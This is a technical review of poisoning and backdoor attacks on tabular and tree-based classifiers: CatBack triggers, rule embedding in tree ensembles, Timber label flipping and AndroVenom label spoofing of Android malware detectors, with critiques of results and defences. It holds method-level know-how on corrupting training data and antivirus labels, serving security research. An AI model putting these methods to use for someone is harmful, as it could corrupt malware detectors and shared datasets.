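Many tables contain categories, such as a person's job, as well as numbers. Earlier backdoors for tables mostly left the categories alone, because an attacker can't move from "driver" to "nurse" by small steps along a gradient. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, removed this obstacle by converting each category to a number according to how rare it is. If a category occurs c times and the most common one in its column occurs c_max times, its number is

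r = (c_max − c)/(c_max − 1).

Suppose a column lists 500 clerks, 300 drivers, 300 nurses and one pilot. Clerks become 0 and the pilot becomes 1. Drivers and nurses would both become 0.40, so the method adds a small offset to nurses, making them 0.41. The attacker keeps a table of these numbers to convert them back to categories.

The attacker then trains a neural network on the converted data and looks for one set of changes, δ, that makes the network assign altered rows to the target class. The altered row x′ is x + δ, with any value outside a column's normal range moved back to the nearest limit. Gradient descent finds the δ that gives the lowest average of

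−log f(x′) + 0.1 · |x′ − m|₁ + 0.1 · |x′ − m|₂²,

where f(x′) is the probability that the network gives the target class and m is a row made up of the most common value in each column. The first term rewards success. The other two keep the altered rows close to common values, using the sum of the differences and the sum of their squares. Tajalli and colleagues write that these terms also limit the number of columns the trigger changes. The formula doesn't do this directly, because it measures the distance from the most common values and not from the original row.

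Finally, the attacker adds δ to randomly selected rows, gives each one the target label and converts the numbers back to categories. Someone else trains a model on the poisoned data.

XGBoost lacks the gradients this method needs, so Tajalli and colleagues designed the trigger on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data. They called this a black-box attack because the attacker did not know the victim's type of model or control its training. But the attacker had the entire training set and could change any feature or label in it. In FAIL terms, the attacker lacked knowledge only of the algorithm.

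With 1% of rows poisoned, CatBack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests across four types of model. The lowest rate reported for XGBoost was 93.55%, on a table of bank customers, and accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The next table compares CatBack's success rates against XGBoost with those of two simpler attacks, all at 2% poisoning. BadNets, adapted from an attack on images, puts random but valid values in about 8% of the features. Tabdoor is an earlier attack designed for tables.

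| Dataset | Rows | BadNets | Tabdoor | CatBack | CatBack, attacker has 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 99.98 | 18.61 | 99.51 | 95.35 |
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 99.73 | 99.31 | 97.27 | 82.69 |
| Forest cover | 588,892 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 99.87 |
| Higgs boson | 11,000,000 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.51 |

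BadNets, which uses no optimisation, did at least as well as CatBack on all five datasets. CatBack's large advantage over the simpler attacks came mainly from its results on neural networks. Against boosted trees, which easily isolate rows with unusual values, control of the labels seems to matter more than the design of the trigger.

The success rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the trigger is designed to fool a clean neural network, so it might also fool a clean XGBoost model, and the main results don't include that comparison. Second, every altered row that the model assigns to the target class counts as a success, even if it already belonged there. This matters most for the credit card data, where 99.8% of transactions are legitimate. When the attacker's aim was to make transactions look legitimate, the reported success rate with 1% poisoning was 99.87%. If the test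 included ordinary transactions, a model with no backdoor would have scored about the same.

CatBack may still be harder to detect than a simpler attack. Tajalli and colleagues ran an isolation forest on two datasets, and it found none of the 520 poisoned rows in the census data and none of the 9,296 in the forest-cover data. It flagged as many rows as were poisoned in each, so a random choice would have caught about 10 and 186. The poisoned rows evidently looked more ordinary than the average clean row, as expected, since CatBack pulls them toward common values. Three of the other defences, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and Fine-Pruning, examine the inside of a neural network, and the published results for them don't cover XGBoost.

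The researchers also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's AutoML service, which trains a model automatically. With 2% poisoning, the attack succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning. AutoML chooses its own algorithms, so this is evidence about automated training services rather than trees specifically.

### Writing a rule into the trees

An attacker who can reach the trained model may not need to poison its data. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, treated a backdoor as a rule embedded in the model, such as "if these features fall within these ranges, answer harmless". The same technique can add useful rules, for instance when there is little training data. They required the rule to preserve the model's ordinary performance, to be verifiable by its owner, and to be hard for others to detect.

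*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool apparently based on this work, which can embed such a rule in a decision tree or random forest in two ways. The first leaves the training algorithm unchanged and progressively adds counterexamples to the training data. These are inputs that meet the rule's conditions but don't yet receive the chosen answer. The attacker must be able to label them with that answer and to retrain the model, or a copy of it, to see which counterexamples remain.

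The second way is to edit the saved trees. Only the first counts as poisoning, because editing the trees leaves the training data unchanged. Editing gives the attacker more certainty than poisoning does. In a forest of 100 trees that decides by majority vote, an attacker who correctly writes the rule into 51 trees controls the answer for every input that meets the rule's conditions. The simplest edit would put the same test at the top of each of those trees, where anyone who opened the file could see it. Spreading the test among lower branches would hide it better.

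Huang and colleagues found that embedding a rule takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. As a defence, they developed a way to extract a hidden rule with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Extraction is an NP computation, a kind for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They concluded that the attacker may have a computational advantage over the defender.

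That conclusion applies to a defender who has only the finished model and wants to recover the rule. It doesn't prove that every extraction method must be slow, because the researchers analysed only their own. Many defenders have the easier task of detecting a later edit. A model's owner can do this by keeping a digital fingerprint of the original file and comparing it with the current file's fingerprint, without finding out what the edit does. This wouldn't help if the model already contained the backdoor when the owner received it, or if the backdoor came from poisoned data.

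### A backdoor as a laboratory test

Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, used a backdoor for a different purpose. They had developed a way to add data to a trained set of boosted trees, or delete data from it, without retraining from scratch. The method recalculates the gain of the splits in each tree with the new data included or the old data removed. It keeps an existing split if it is still among the best tenth of the candidates, and otherwise regrows the branch below it. It then updates the predictions in the leaves, without changing the number of trees.

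A backdoor tests such a method much more clearly than ordinary accuracy does. The model can learn the trigger only from the rows that carry it, whereas adding or removing a few rows barely changes accuracy, whether or not the update works. Lin and colleagues set the first few features of some training rows to a fixed value and gave those rows a chosen label. They trained a model on the clean rows, added the poisoned ones and then deleted them. The table gives the percentage of triggered test rows that received the chosen label.

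| Dataset | Classes | Before adding poison | After adding it | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 10 | 8.91 | 100 | 9.69 |
| Pendigits | 10 | 3.97 | 100 | 5.55 |
| Letter | 26 | 1.38 | 100 | 3.48 |
| Covtype | 7 | 47.83 | 100 | 51.71 |

Like the update, training on all the data at once gave 100% on every dataset. Accuracy on clean test data never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The starting figure for Covtype is probably high because a clean model would assign many rows to the chosen class anyway.

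Lin and colleagues concluded that deletion had removed the backdoor. But the rates stayed 0.8 to 3.9 points above their starting values on all four datasets, so a small effect of the poison may remain after deletion.

The method could help a defender who already knows which rows are poisoned, but it doesn't help find them. Deleting 0.1% of the Covtype training data took about half a second, compared with about nine seconds to train the model. The method could also speed up an attack if a detector's owner used it to add new data continually, because poison could affect the model before the next full round of training.

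### Who could obtain the necessary access?

These backdoors require very different kinds of access, and the person best placed to plant one is often not an ordinary malware author.

| Backdoor | Access it requires | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Android trigger | Ability to contribute apps; probably also a model on which to score triggers | A malware author, if the labels come out as planned |
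| Network trigger | Control of software on a monitored network, and a sample of similar traffic | An intruder already inside the network, or an employee |
| CatBack | Ability to rewrite rows and labels before training | Someone who publishes or prepares the dataset |
| Rule added through data | Ability to add labelled examples and retrain a model to check them | A contractor who supplies data or trains the model |
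| Rule added by editing trees | Ability to replace the saved model | A contractor who delivers the model, or an intruder on the owner's computers |
| Backdoor in the update test | Full control of the data, labels and updates | The researchers themselves |

The attack by Li and colleagues and the network attack are both designed for outsiders who cannot set labels, so both depend on a process the attacker doesn't control to label the poison as harmless. The network attack also requires the intruder to be active while the owner is recording traffic for training. An intruder who arrives after training can't plant this backdoor until the owner retrains the classifier.

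CatBack is also a practical attack, but for someone who can publish a poisoned copy of a public table. Companies and researchers often download such tables and trust the labels, so the attacker could reach many victims without knowing who they are. A malware author who submits files to VirusTotal lacks that control over labels, so CatBack's success rates are weak evidence of what that person could achieve.

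An attacker who can edit the trees could also replace the whole model, so a backdoor is useful to them mainly because the altered model still passes the owner's tests.

The 100% success rate in the update test isn't comparable with the rates for the other attacks. Lin and colleagues used the backdoor only to check whether the model had learned and then forgotten particular rows, so they did not need to hide the trigger, obtain believable labels or keep a program working.

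## Timber: an attacker who knows the whole training process, 2024–2025

Most label-flipping attacks on trees flip labels chosen at random or by a simple rule. Calzavara and colleagues asked how much more damage an attacker could do by calculating the effect of each flip on the trees. Their attack, Timber, appeared online in October 2024 and at a conference in April 2025.

Timber is an availability attack. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and may flip up to k labels but cannot change any features. Calzavara and colleagues give two examples of people who could falsify labels. One gives low ratings to chosen products in a public catalogue to mislead a recommender system. The other opens a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate to mislead a filter that learns from users' reports. Neither person would normally know the whole training set, so full knowledge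 is a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

### Why the best flips are hard to find

An attacker can't feasibly try every possible set of k flips, train a tree on each and keep the most damaging set. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 flips in 1,000 examples, and about 10⁷⁰⁴ sets of 500 flips in 5,000 examples.

Greedy search takes much less computation. The attacker flips one label, trains a new model, records its accuracy and restores the label. After doing this for every example, the attacker makes the most damaging flip permanent and repeats the process. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) used this method against a linear classifier. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the classifier's error to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level on three datasets. But the training set had only 100 examples, so the whole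 search took fewer than 2,000 rounds of training.

The number of models grows with n · k, where n is the number of training examples and k is the number of flips. For 5,000 examples and 500 flips, the search would train up to 2.5 million trees. At a tenth of a second per tree, this would take almost three days.

Greedy search can also miss flips that do harm only when combined. Suppose a leaf that cannot be split further holds four positives and one negative. Flipping one positive leaves three positives and two negatives, so no prediction changes. Flipping two reverses the leaf's label, but the search may never get to the second flip because the first gains nothing alone.

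### How one flip changes a split

Timber makes the greedy search faster by working out in advance which parts of a tree a flip could change. The eleven-point example from the start of this report shows how. Its split, here called A, sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right, which gives an information gain of 0.16.

The gain depends only on how many positives and negatives are on each side, so flipping any positive on the left has the same effect, and there are only four cases. Flipping a positive on the left lowers the gain to 0.05, and flipping a negative on the right lowers it to 0.07. Flipping the one negative on the left raises the gain to 0.44, because that side then holds only positives. Flipping a positive on the right raises it to 0.31.

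The tree changes its split only if some other candidate now has a larger gain. Suppose candidate B sends five positives and two negatives left, and one positive and three negatives right. Its gain is 0.15, just below A's. The table compares the two splits after each kind of flip.

| Flipped point | Gain of A | Gain of B if the point is on B's left | Gain of B if the point is on B's right |
|---|---|---|---|
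| Positive on A's left | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Negative on A's left | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Positive on A's right | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Negative on A's right | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Flipping the label of any positive point on A's left makes B the better split, but flipping the negative point there never does. On A's right, flipping a positive point makes B better only if the point is on B's right, and flipping a negative point does so only if it is on B's left.

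Calzavara and colleagues call an example stable at a node if flipping its label would leave the node's split unchanged. To find the stable examples, Timber checks whether a flip would make any other candidate beat the chosen split. If two splits have equal gains, the training algorithm chooses the one it considers first. The extra work is small because the algorithm already computes one gain for each candidate, and Timber computes at most four more from the same counts.

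### Retraining one branch

The attack on a single tree works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a tree on the clean data and records the stable examples at each node.
2. They pick a training example and follow its path down from the root to the first node where it is not stable, or to a leaf if it is stable all the way.
3. They flip its label and retrain only the part of the tree from that point down.
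4. They measure the accuracy of the resulting tree, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other examples, starting each time from the original labels.
5. They make the most damaging flip permanent, train a new tree and return to step 2, until they have made k flips.

If no flip lowers accuracy, the attacker makes the one that raises it least. This doesn't help the attacker immediately, but it may change the tree enough that a later flip lowers accuracy.

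In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a tree is trained on 1,000 examples. Flipping one of them leaves the root's split unchanged but changes the split at its left child, which holds 400 examples, so only that branch needs retraining. By their worst-case formula, training time for n examples grows with n² log n, so retraining on 400 examples takes about a seventh as long as retraining on all 1,000.

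The shortcut only makes the attack faster. The retrained branch is the same one full training would produce, so Timber chooses the same flips as plain greedy search.

### Early stopping, forests and boosting

A faster variant accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. Calzavara and colleagues estimate that if the attacker finds one after trying a tenth of the examples, the number of trees falls from 2.5 million to 250,000. Timber with early stopping also starts with the examples that need the least retraining. It scores each example by the share of the training set at the first node where the example is not stable. The flip in the 1,000-example tree would score 0.4.

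The method extends easily to random forests because each tree trains independently. The attacker records the stable examples in every tree, averages each example's scores, and measures the accuracy of the whole forest after each flip. If the attacker can retrain all the trees in parallel, the highest score is more useful than the average because the slowest tree determines how long retraining takes.

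The shortcut is harder to use on boosted trees because each tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it. A flipped label may change an early tree, which changes the errors that every later tree has to correct. This can happen even if the early tree's splits all stay the same, because the flip changes the value in one leaf. That changes the pseudo-residuals of every example in the leaf, and the next tree is trained on them.

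This protects boosted trees only from the shortcut, since an attacker with enough time can still run plain greedy search on them. Calzavara and colleagues left a faster attack on boosted trees to future work. Lin and colleagues' method for adding and deleting training data without full retraining might make one possible, since flipping a label amounts to deleting an example and adding it back with the other label. But their method only approximates full retraining, so an attacker using it might choose different flips than with full retraining.

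### How long the attacks took

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attacks on four public datasets, training the forests on 80% of each. Spambase contains emails, Musk2 describes musk and non-musk molecules, Wine contains chemical measurements of wines, and Breast describes tumours. The table gives the time needed to flip 10% of the labels, using 16 parallel threads and a limit of ten hours.

| Dataset | Training examples | Greedy | Timber | Greedy, early stopping | Timber, early stopping |
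|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 5,278 | Over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 5,197 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
| Breast | 455 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

The shortcut helped most on Musk2, where it made both versions about six times faster. On Wine it saved about a tenth of the time. More than 60% of the examples in Musk2 and Spambase had average scores below 0.5, compared with fewer than 30% in Wine, so a flip in Wine usually meant retraining most of a tree. On Breast, the smallest dataset, Timber was slower than plain greedy search because the bookkeeping took more time than it saved.

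Calzavara and colleagues describe the attack as feasible on large datasets, but their largest training set had fewer than 5,300 examples. Flipping 1% of the labels in EMBER2024 would take about 26,000 rounds, each testing 2.6 million candidates, for a total of nearly 70 billion partial retrainings. An attacker would have to rely on early stopping or test only a small sample of the files.

### How much damage they did

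The attacker flipped labels only in the positive class. Calzavara and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an attacker may want to disrupt the detection of one class, such as spam. The table gives test-set results after the attacker flipped 10% of all training labels.

| Dataset | Share of positives flipped | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, Timber with early stopping | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Timber |
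|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | About 65% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 96% | 88% |
| Wine | About 40% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 99% | 86% |
| Spambase | About 25% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 94% | 81% |
| Breast | About 16% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 96% | 71% |

The shares in the second column follow from the class sizes. Calzavara and colleagues don't say which class is positive, but the F1 scores and accuracies are compatible only if the positive class is the smaller one in the first three datasets and the larger one in Breast. The larger class in Breast is harmless tumours, so the attack there mainly caused false alarms, not missed cancers.

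Calzavara and colleagues consider flipping 10% of the labels an upper bound for a realistic attack, and call the 10% to 30% that Anisetti and colleagues used unrealistic. But on Musk2, 10% of all labels is about two thirds of the positives. A classifier that learns from such data will miss most musks, whichever labels the attacker flips. Judging by its F1 score and accuracy, the forest poisoned by Timber recognised only about a quarter of them. Its accuracy of 88% was barely better than the 85% it would have scored by always answering "not a musk".

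The comparison with simpler attacks is therefore more informative than the size of the loss. On Musk2, the entropy attack, which ranks examples by uncertainty and uses no information about the forest, lowered the F1 score to 0.49. This was about four fifths of Timber's reduction, and the attack took only seconds. A forest that recognised one third of the musks and raised no false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.50, so the entropy attack may have done little more than remove two thirds of the correct positive labels. Timber's search lowered the score by a further 0.10. The entropy and K-Medoids attacks did less damage than Timber on all four datasets.

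Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of the results because the flips did so little damage. They give no figures and don't say whether they flipped only positive labels, which would make a large difference. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels across all classes lowered a forest's accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.75 percentage points. The best evidence for choosing flips carefully comes from the Breast dataset, where Timber lowered accuracy by 25 points by flipping only a sixth of the positive labels.

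Early stopping did less damage than the full search on three datasets but more on Musk2, where the F1 score fell to 0.34 with early stopping and 0.39 with the full search. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the greedy method, which doesn't guarantee the best result. The choice of measure also contributes, because Timber picks the flips that most reduce accuracy rather than F1 score. On Musk2, both versions lowered accuracy to 88% and differed only in F1 score.

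Starting with the examples that took the least computation to test also seems to have made the flips slightly more harmful. Timber with early stopping did more damage than greedy search with early stopping on three datasets and was one point behind on Spambase. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that small, local changes to the trees add up more steadily than large ones.

### Two defences

The defender first tried to correct the labels before training, with a method that Paudice and colleagues had proposed alongside their attack. For each training example, the defender finds the nearest neighbours in feature space. If a large enough share of them have the same label, the defender gives the example that label. For example, with eight neighbours and a threshold of 75%, an email labelled "legitimate" is relabelled "spam" if at least six of its neighbours are spam. The defender can repeat the procedure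 several times.

Paudice and colleagues reasoned that an aggressive attacker flips labels far from the boundary between the classes, where false labels stand out. Near the boundary, their method may also change true labels to false ones, but they expected this to happen about equally in both classes. In their tests on a linear classifier, the method almost completely repaired the damage from 20% poisoning, but it slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

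The other defence, hash bagging, comes from *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022). Like Levine and Feizi's method, it assigns examples to subsets by hash and takes a vote, but its subsets can overlap. Calzavara and colleagues tried 5 to 40 subsets, each containing 2.5% to 20% of the data. With 40 subsets that each contain 20% of the data, each example is used to train eight of the 40 forests on average.

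The next table gives F1 scores with 10% of labels flipped.

| Attack and defence | Musk2 | Wine | Spambase | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Timber, no defence | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Timber, labels corrected | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Timber, bagging | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Early stopping, no defence | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Early stopping, labels corrected | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
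| Early stopping, bagging | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Each defence recovered about half of the lost F1 score on average. Both recovered almost all of it on Breast, where the classes are so easy to separate that a single split reaches an F1 score of 0.95, but less than half of it on Musk2.

Label correction depends on true labels outnumbering false ones in each neighbourhood. If the attacker had spread the false labels evenly among the musks, there would have been a 47% chance that at least six of a musk's eight nearest musks had the false label, and only a 2% chance that at least six had the true label. Correction would then have made the labels worse. But it improved the F1 score, so the flips were probably uneven, with some groups of musks keeping mostly true labels.

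The attack made far too many flips (about 368 on Spambase) for the voting guarantee to apply, as in Anisetti and colleagues' experiments, so any benefit from bagging here comes from averaging.

These tests favoured the defender in two ways. Calzavara and colleagues chose each defence's settings by its F1 score on validation data, which a real defender could do only with trustworthy labels. The attacker also chose the flips without considering the defence. A fully informed attacker could include the defence in the search and would probably do more damage, though each trial would take longer.

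Timber's evaluation did not include a defence that Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) had designed for single trees in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that no single example has much influence on the result. In its basic form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the defender chooses ε. Changing k examples can multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, ten label flips can raise a probability by at most about 11%, but 368 flips can raise it up to 40-fold. Such a guarantee would therefore be of little use against Timber's larger budgets.

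### How much depends on full knowledge

An attacker who can rewrite any label in a dataset can usually read the rest of it. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), which studies models trained by gradient descent, gives the example of an employee at a data provider who can edit the labels but not the features. This employee might also guess the victim's settings by tuning a forest on the same data. It is therefore plausible to assume that an insider knows the training data and settings, but not that someone who runs a few false accounts does.

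Calzavara and colleagues never specify which data the attacker uses to measure the damage. They define accuracy as the share of correct predictions on the test set, and the only split they describe is between training and test data. The attacker may therefore have chosen the flips using the same test examples on which the damage was later measured. If so, the results overstate what an attacker without those examples could achieve, because hundreds of rounds of selection would exploit chance features of a small test set. The risk is greatest for Breast, which has only 114 test examples. Paudice and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their attacker a separate validation set, though they called even that unrealistic in practice. The code that Calzavara and colleagues published should show which data their attacker used.

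The Timber paper also doesn't mention whether the attacker knows the forest's random choices. Two forests trained on the same data with the same settings will differ because of these choices, so Timber can match full retraining exactly only if the choices stay fixed. An attacker with the victim's code might know the random seed, the number that determines these choices, but one who knows only the settings would be attacking a slightly different forest from the one the victim trains.

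The design of the forests made this less of an obstacle. Calzavara and colleagues switched off bootstrap sampling, the random draw of examples for each tree, so every flipped label reached every tree. With the usual sampling, each flip would miss about a third of the trees, and the attacker would also have to know which ones. Their forests were also small, with 7 trees for Musk2, 14 for Wine and Breast, and 15 for Spambase, chosen from a range of 2 to 15. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, tested poisoning on forests of 100 trees. A larger and more varied forest depends less on the details of any one tree, so flips chosen to exploit those details should do less harm.

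The bagging results suggest roughly how much damage would remain, because the defended forests were trained on different samples than the forest the attacker studied. Most of the damage carried over on Musk2, as expected when two thirds of the positive labels are false, but none of Timber's damage carried over on Breast. This evidence is indirect, since voting itself also reduces the damage, but it suggests that Timber's most impressive result with few flips may depend on knowing the exact forest. A test on a forest with the same settings and a different random seed would show this more clearly.

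### Was Timber the first attack designed for trees?

Calzavara and colleagues call Timber the first white-box poisoning attack on decision trees, and say they know of no earlier poisoning attack designed specifically for trees or tree ensembles. Earlier attacks had harmed trees, but were not necessarily designed for them. Wang and colleagues poisoned forests in 2014, Suciu and colleagues did so in 2018, and Severi and colleagues attacked LightGBM in 2020. All three attacks would work on other models too. Ecosyste.ms' *ids-backdoor* lists the code for a 2019 paper on backdoors in intrusion detectors, which includes a random forest of 100 trees.

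Calzavara and colleagues describe the attack in Chang and Im's 2020 paper, *Data Poisoning Attack on Random Forest Classification Model*, as model-agnostic because it uses the distributions of the features, not the trained forest, to choose which labels to flip.

Huang, Zhao and Huang published a stronger counterexample in the same year, which Calzavara and colleagues do not cite. Their method was designed for tree ensembles, and one version plants a hidden rule by adding training examples. The broader claim that nobody had designed a poisoning attack for tree ensembles is therefore hard to defend. The narrower claim still seems right, because Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor and did not try to lower accuracy. Their data-based version also does not change the training algorithm and checks only which inputs still get the wrong answer. Timber is apparently the first attack to choose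 its poison by calculating how a tree selects its splits.

Antidote, a defensive tool that Drews and colleagues built to certify predictions, had already used label counts, as Timber does, to work out which splits could become the best after a limited change to the data. Running Timber and the label-flip version of Antidote on the same tree would show the gap between the budget that is provably harmless and the budget that does measurable harm, but neither team's experiments include that comparison.

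### Work since Timber

Little research seems to have built on Timber. A university publication record for the paper by Calzavara and colleagues lists no citations in Scopus, though the count is undated. Neither dblp's *Lorenzo Cazzaro*, a bibliography updated in November 2025, nor Cazzaro's own *Publications* lists a sequel on poisoning. Both list work by team members on related subjects, including boosted trees whose behaviour is easier to verify and watermarks for tree ensembles.

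A separate Italian-led group studied a similar attacker at about the same time. Bena (2025), in *New Paper Accepted*, describes two attacks that poison one class of a decision tree's training data, and reports tests on Musk2 and Spambase with budgets of 2% to 11%. Like Timber, the attacks mainly reduced recall, the share of positives that the model finds.

Their defence divides the training set among 3 to 33 trees that vote, and assigns examples according to how suspicious they seem rather than by hash. It estimates suspicion from each example's distance to the class boundary, to its neighbours and to the opposite class. One option spreads the suspicious examples evenly among the trees. Another sends the most suspicious ones to a single tree, which may become useless but has only one vote.

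The researchers also tested this approach with perfect knowledge of which examples were poisoned, to find the best result it could achieve. It worked well on Spambase but apparently not on Musk2, which Bena called a "very weak dataset". Musk2, where Timber did the most damage, may therefore be unusually easy to attack.

Calzavara and colleagues left several tasks for future work, including targeted attacks and attacks that alter features but not labels. In a targeted attack, the attacker would try to change the prediction on one chosen input instead of lowering overall accuracy. Most label flips leave a single tree's prediction on that input unchanged, so the attacker would have little to guide the search for useful flips. With a forest, the attacker could measure progress better by counting the trees that vote for the wrong answer, since that count can rise one tree at a time.

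## Label spoofing through antivirus engines, 2025–2026

Timber assumes an attacker who can rewrite labels. In label spoofing, an attacker without that access alters a harmless file so that antivirus engines label it malicious. Lan and colleagues described the idea in March 2025, along with AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware detectors, and published the final version a year later.

AndroVenom can get harmless apps labeled as malware, but not the reverse. That would suit the developer in Suciu and colleagues' example, who wants a competitor's app blocked. Lan and colleagues add that a government could use label spoofing to censor an app under the pretext of security.

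### How a harmless app gets a malicious label

Antivirus engines often search for signatures, which are hashes, strings or code patterns taken from known malware. AndroVenom's attacker places a tiny file with a well-known signature inside a harmless app. The app works as before, but engines that scan its contents detect the file and report the whole app as malware.

Lan and colleagues looked for files that more than 20 engines detected and assigned to a recognisable malware family. The files also had to be of a type common in ordinary apps, so that an analyst would not find them odd. The attacker hides one of these files among the app's resources, such as images and screen layouts, because the feature extractors in the study ignore resources.

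The label therefore changes while the features stay the same. A spoofed app has the same effect on the classifier as an ordinary label flip, but the attacker never touches the label database. The attacker needs to know of a part of the app that the detector does not examine, but nothing about the learning algorithm or the training data.

Whether the engines make a mistake is debatable. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an engine correctly detects a known malicious file, even though the app containing it is harmless. The error comes later, when someone building a training set treats that detection as proof that the app is malware.

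### The test on VirusTotal

Altering an app and rebuilding it can fail, so Lan and colleagues first rebuilt 20,769 harmless apps without adding anything. This worked for 20,284 (97.7%). They then added a randomly chosen marker file to each, which increased the typical app's size by about 1.4%.

They submitted only 160 of the spoofed apps to VirusTotal to avoid contaminating public data. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 detections per app from the 62 available engines. They also submitted all 20,284 apps rebuilt without a marker, and no engine flagged any of them, so the rebuilding itself did not cause the detections.

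Separate evidence supports the mechanism. In *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected VirusTotal reports on about 179,000 altered apps. Some engines still recognised malware with encrypted code by reading unencrypted files in its resource folders. Anyone who rebuilds an app must sign it with a new key, but re-signing malware lowered its detections by about a quarter, so a new signature is unlikely to explain why engines flagged the spoofed apps.

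Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that 20 engines flagged a spoofed app on average, but the average they measured was 13. That would normally be enough for a malicious label under EMBER2024's threshold of five, but not under the original EMBER's threshold of 40. A strict threshold would keep these apps out of the malicious class, but it would also exclude real malware that fewer engines recognise.

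A second test ran phone antivirus products without an internet connection. Nine of the 14 products still worked, and each of the 19,067 spoofed apps that could be installed was flagged by at least one of them. Lan and colleagues give the average detection rate as 2%, which is impossible, since one product out of nine is 11%. They may have meant an average of two products per app.

The AndroVenom team believes it was the first to identify attacks that make antivirus engines flag harmless programs, but the idea is older. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several antivirus companies, including its own. The statement answered a Reuters report based on accusations by former employees. According to Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, the former employees said that Kaspersky had inserted bad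 code into common programs and submitted them anonymously so that rivals would flag the originals. The company's chief executive denied this. Krebs on Security (2015) reported, from interviews with the head of the rival firm Dr.Web, that both companies had run experiments to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' verdicts. AndroVenom adds the next step, in which a classifier learns from the false verdicts.

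### Spoofing thousands of apps

Lan and colleagues simulated the training attacks on about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. They repeated each experiment with ten random splits, using 80% of the apps for training and the rest for testing. The boosted trees used Drebin's features, which record permissions, API calls and network addresses. One random forest used features from MaMaDroid, which measures how often one kind of API call follows another. The other used features from MalScan, which measures how central sensitive functions are in an app's network of calls.

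In the availability attack, the simulated attacker spoofs randomly chosen harmless apps. In the main results, the harm appears as missed malware rather than false alarms, because Lan and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold to keep its false positive rate fixed. Spoofing raises the scores of harmless apps, so the threshold has to rise too, and more malware falls below it.

The table shows the percentage of malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the standard deviation over the ten splits.

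| Model and features | No spoofing | 1% spoofed | 5% spoofed | 10% spoofed | 20% spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 85.2 ± 4.3 | 83.9 ± 6.8 | 78.1 ± 6.5 | 76.8 ± 6.4 | 71.8 ± 8.2 |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 60.0 ± 9.2 | 56.4 ± 8.5 | 53.0 ± 9.1 | 50.1 ± 9.9 | 40.8 ± 12.0 |
| Random forest, MalScan | 67.8 ± 3.4 | 66.0 ± 10.0 | 67.0 ± 5.6 | 62.8 ± 6.8 | 56.2 ± 8.4 |
| Linear support vector machine, Drebin | 60.1 ± 5.4 | 56.9 ± 5.9 | 48.1 ± 8.4 | 39.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4 ± 5.0 |
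| Neural network, Drebin | 54.9 ± 13.5 | 43.3 ± 13.5 | 14.7 ± 6.4 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 7.9 ± 8.8 |

With 20% spoofing, the tree models lost between 12 and 19 percentage points, while the linear model lost 37 and the neural network 47. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tree models lost only five to seven points.

The percentages understate how much the attacker changed. Lan and colleagues describe them as shares of the harmless training apps, but the app counts show they are shares of the whole training set. At the 20% level, the attacker spoofed 6,575 of about 32,900 training apps, which is about 40% of the harmless ones. These spoofed apps made up 29% of all the apps then labelled malicious. The trees therefore withstood heavier poisoning than the percentages imply.

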